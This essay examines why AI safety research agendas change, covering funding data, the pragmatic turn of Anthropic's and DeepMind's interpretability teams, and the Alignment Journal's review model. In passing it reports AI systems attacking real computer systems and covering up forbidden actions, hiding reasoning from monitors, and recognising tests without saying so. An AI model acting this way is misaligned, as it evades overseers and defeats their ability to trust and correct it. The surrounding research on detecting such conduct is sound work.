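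An agenda can also shrink because an organization changes its mission. In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where agent foundations began, shifted from research to communications and policy. The agenda lost the organization that had worked on it longest, although its problems were still unsolved.

According to the history, grants and paper counts often diverge. If grants determined agendas, we would expect both to rise together, with grants rising first. The history could assign only about $1 million in grants to interpretability, which had about 37 times as many preprints as we would expect from that sum at the field's average number of preprints per dollar. This is only weak evidence against Hendrycks's suggestion that grantmakers drove the growth of interpretability, because the $1 million excludes what companies spend on their own researchers. It also excludes grants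 for interpretability fellows at programmes like MATS, because those grants would probably count as "field-building", the category that received the most money.

In other areas the money did come first. Redwood Research, a non-profit that later developed AI control, received $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy in 2021, before many papers on control had appeared. Redwood may not have planned that agenda when it got the money, but the grant helped pay the people who came up with it. Safety evaluations had no itemized grants before 2024 and have since received about $97 million. Nearly four-fifths of that is budgets for government institutes in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, so the total depends on counting those budgets as money for evaluations.

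### Why did Anthropic's interpretability team change course?

Anthropic's interpretability team has explained why it changed its priorities, which totals like these can't show. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how the team moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team had tried to break models down into interpretable components and explain how these interact. By December 2026 it was concentrating on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour that their written reasoning doesn't reveal and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science.

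The team now puts more weight on usefulness in the near future. This looks like the effect of a research value, but the team may have kept the same goal and changed its mind about how to reach it. Safety was the purpose from the start. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper on transformers by Elhage and colleagues, who hoped that reverse-engineering models would help to explain current safety problems and anticipate those of future models.

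One possible reason is that the models changed. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its written reasoning could miss more. AI systems, including Claude, had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time, and interpretability is an obvious way to try to find out. Researchers could have changed their agenda in response without changing their research values.

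The team also had better tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one language model to put another model's internal state into words, and a further model to reconstruct the state from that description. Both get a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. Nothing in this training directly rewards true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A team that can get results like this in a few weeks has less reason to wait for a complete theory.

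The older approach had also disappointed. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, whereas translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. But it is too early to say that full explanation has failed. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had misread its early evidence. Researchers had found neurons that responded to apparently unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Many then trained a second model, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

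Cammarata thinks neurons were hard to interpret mostly because of weak tools and the design of InceptionV1, the image model that early researchers studied. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In newer designs with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. Cammarata calls this explanation a working hypothesis, and Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, has a commercial interest in positive results. As testingthewaters points out, outsiders also don't know whether the methods would work on companies' private models. Even if every neuron made sense on its own, researchers would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

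Money may have mattered too, since tools that help Anthropic check its models before release are useful to its business. But the older aim still attracts commercial interest. Goodfire has raised $50 million from investors, and according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, in 2026 OpenAI discussed acquiring the company or partnering with it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

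Expecting very capable systems soon would also have pushed the team away from its long-term aim.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change, which helps narrow down the causes. It announced the change on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it considered critical to making AGI go well. This was before Claude Mythos 5.2 existed and before Anthropic published its method for translating internal states into text, so neither is likely to have caused DeepMind's change. Disappointing results are a more likely cause, because the team had already reported that sparse autoencoders did poorly on practical tasks.

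The two teams also influenced each other. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of DeepMind named Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect that it was being tested as an important influence. This successful example may have done as much as any argument to make practical work attractive. DeepMind's team also decided to measure its progress by empirical feedback on safety-related tasks, which explicitly changed what it counts as good research. The evidence for a shift in research values is therefore stronger at DeepMind than at Anthropic, where new problems and tools could explain most of the change.

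Several causes probably contributed at once. The table suggests how someone with access to a team's records and members could tell which mattered most.

| Possible main cause | What we would expect to find |
|---|---|
| A change in research values | Members rate old proposals lower than they used to, even when asked to assume the same models, tools and deadlines |
| New behaviour in models | People moved to new projects soon after particular incidents or drops in how much the models' reasoning revealed |
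| Better tools | People moved after the tools worked, and teams without them moved later |
| Failed results | The groups with the worst results moved first, and a breakthrough in full explanation would bring people back |
| Money | Budgets for long-term work fell before researchers lost interest in it |
| Short timelines | Members who expected slower progress in AI mostly stayed with the old agenda |

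Some Goodfire researchers became more hopeful about understanding whole networks, even though they can read the same published results as Anthropic's researchers. This is partial evidence that disappointing results don't force everyone to change course. If Anthropic's team confirmed Cammarata's findings on its own models and still didn't return to that aim, failed results would look like a less important reason for the shift than urgent safety work or short timelines.

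### A journal that turns away benchmark papers

The founders of the Alignment Journal set out to change what the field rewards. They announced the journal in 2026 for foundational research that conferences serve badly. A submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem could qualify, and so could a conceptual argument precise enough to be shown wrong. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim.

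The journal's editors judge papers by correctness, by how much they advance a principled understanding of intelligent systems, and by whether they would be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Papers don't have to be strictly novel, and the editors want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalize an idea. They reject benchmark and dataset papers without review, along with attacks and defences that don't engage with theory, and reports of what someone found inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. A large share of the safety papers at machine learning conferences would probably not meet these criteria.

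Conceptual papers are hard to review, because they offer no score that a hurried reviewer can compare with earlier ones. The Alignment Journal therefore plans to pay reviewers, probably between $500 and $2,000 per paper. In one proposed scheme, the payment in dollars is:

payment = *q*(100 + 20*n*) + 100*w* + 300*a*

Here *n* is the number of pages, *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, *w* is how many weeks early the review arrives, given a four-week deadline, and *a* is 1 if the reviewer also writes a public summary. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn the reviewer $600. An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early with a public summary, would earn $1,500.

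The summary, called a reviewer abstract, appears beside the authors' abstract. It explains the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who is likely to find it worth reading. Without it, readers learn only that the journal accepted the paper, despite weeks of expert effort. Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording with the reviewers and editors.

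The organisers tried a cheaper version of both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, at a cost of about $850 per paper. They had feared quarrels over the abstracts but saw very few. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but answered follow-up questions more slowly. This is weak evidence about whether payment works, because the conference's deadlines may have caused the promptness, and everyone was offered money, so there was no comparison group. The organisers also warn that reviewers may resent an editor's judgement of their work, editors may favour their friends, and some government employees can't accept the money.

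By September 2026 the Alignment Journal had eight senior editors and seven advisers, including Paul Christiano, who originated RLHF. It was inviting submissions of selected papers and planned to open to everyone in October.

The founders' research values explain this agenda unusually well because the founders wrote those values into the journal's rules. But the availability of editors mattered too. The journal says that its choice of topics reflects its editors' expertise, which is strongest in mathematics, statistics and learning theory. When a reader asked about speculative philosophy, one of the organisers replied that the journal could review a field well only if it had a good editor in that field, and that publishing work with less objective standards could harm a new journal's reputation. A preference for work that is easy to check can therefore persist even in a journal that rejects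 benchmark papers.

The journal is possible because a pooled fund for AI safety is paying for its first year, with further support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The funders may share the founders' research values, or they may just have wanted alignment to have a respectable journal. Frustration with existing research probably also motivated the founders, who believe that the pursuit of higher scores has brought too little understanding.

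The founders' expected timelines are harder to infer here. Theory usually takes longer to produce useful results, so a focus on it suggests they expect to have some time. But people who expect superintelligence soon may also want theory, if they think methods developed for today's models will stop working on it. One organiser hopes to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, which suggests some urgency.

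Better AI models could make the journal look more influential than it is. If models can now prove difficult theorems, theoretical alignment research becomes much faster, and the number of papers might rise even without a new journal. Geoffrey Irving, one of the advisers, co-founded a non-profit that uses heavy automation in theoretical and empirical alignment research. To separate the two effects, researchers could compare the growth of theoretical work among people who submit to the journal with its growth among similar people who don't. They could also ask authors, before the journal accepts or rejects their papers, whether they would have done the project if the journal hadn't existed.

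The journal could test some of its ideas more directly. It could offer reviewers the full payment for a random half of submissions and a small flat fee for the rest, then ask experts who don't know the fee to rate the reviews. To find out whether acceptance affects careers, it could compare the later grants and jobs of researchers whose papers it narrowly accepted with those of researchers whose papers it narrowly rejected. If the accepted group did no better, ambitious young researchers would have little reason to give up benchmarks for theory.
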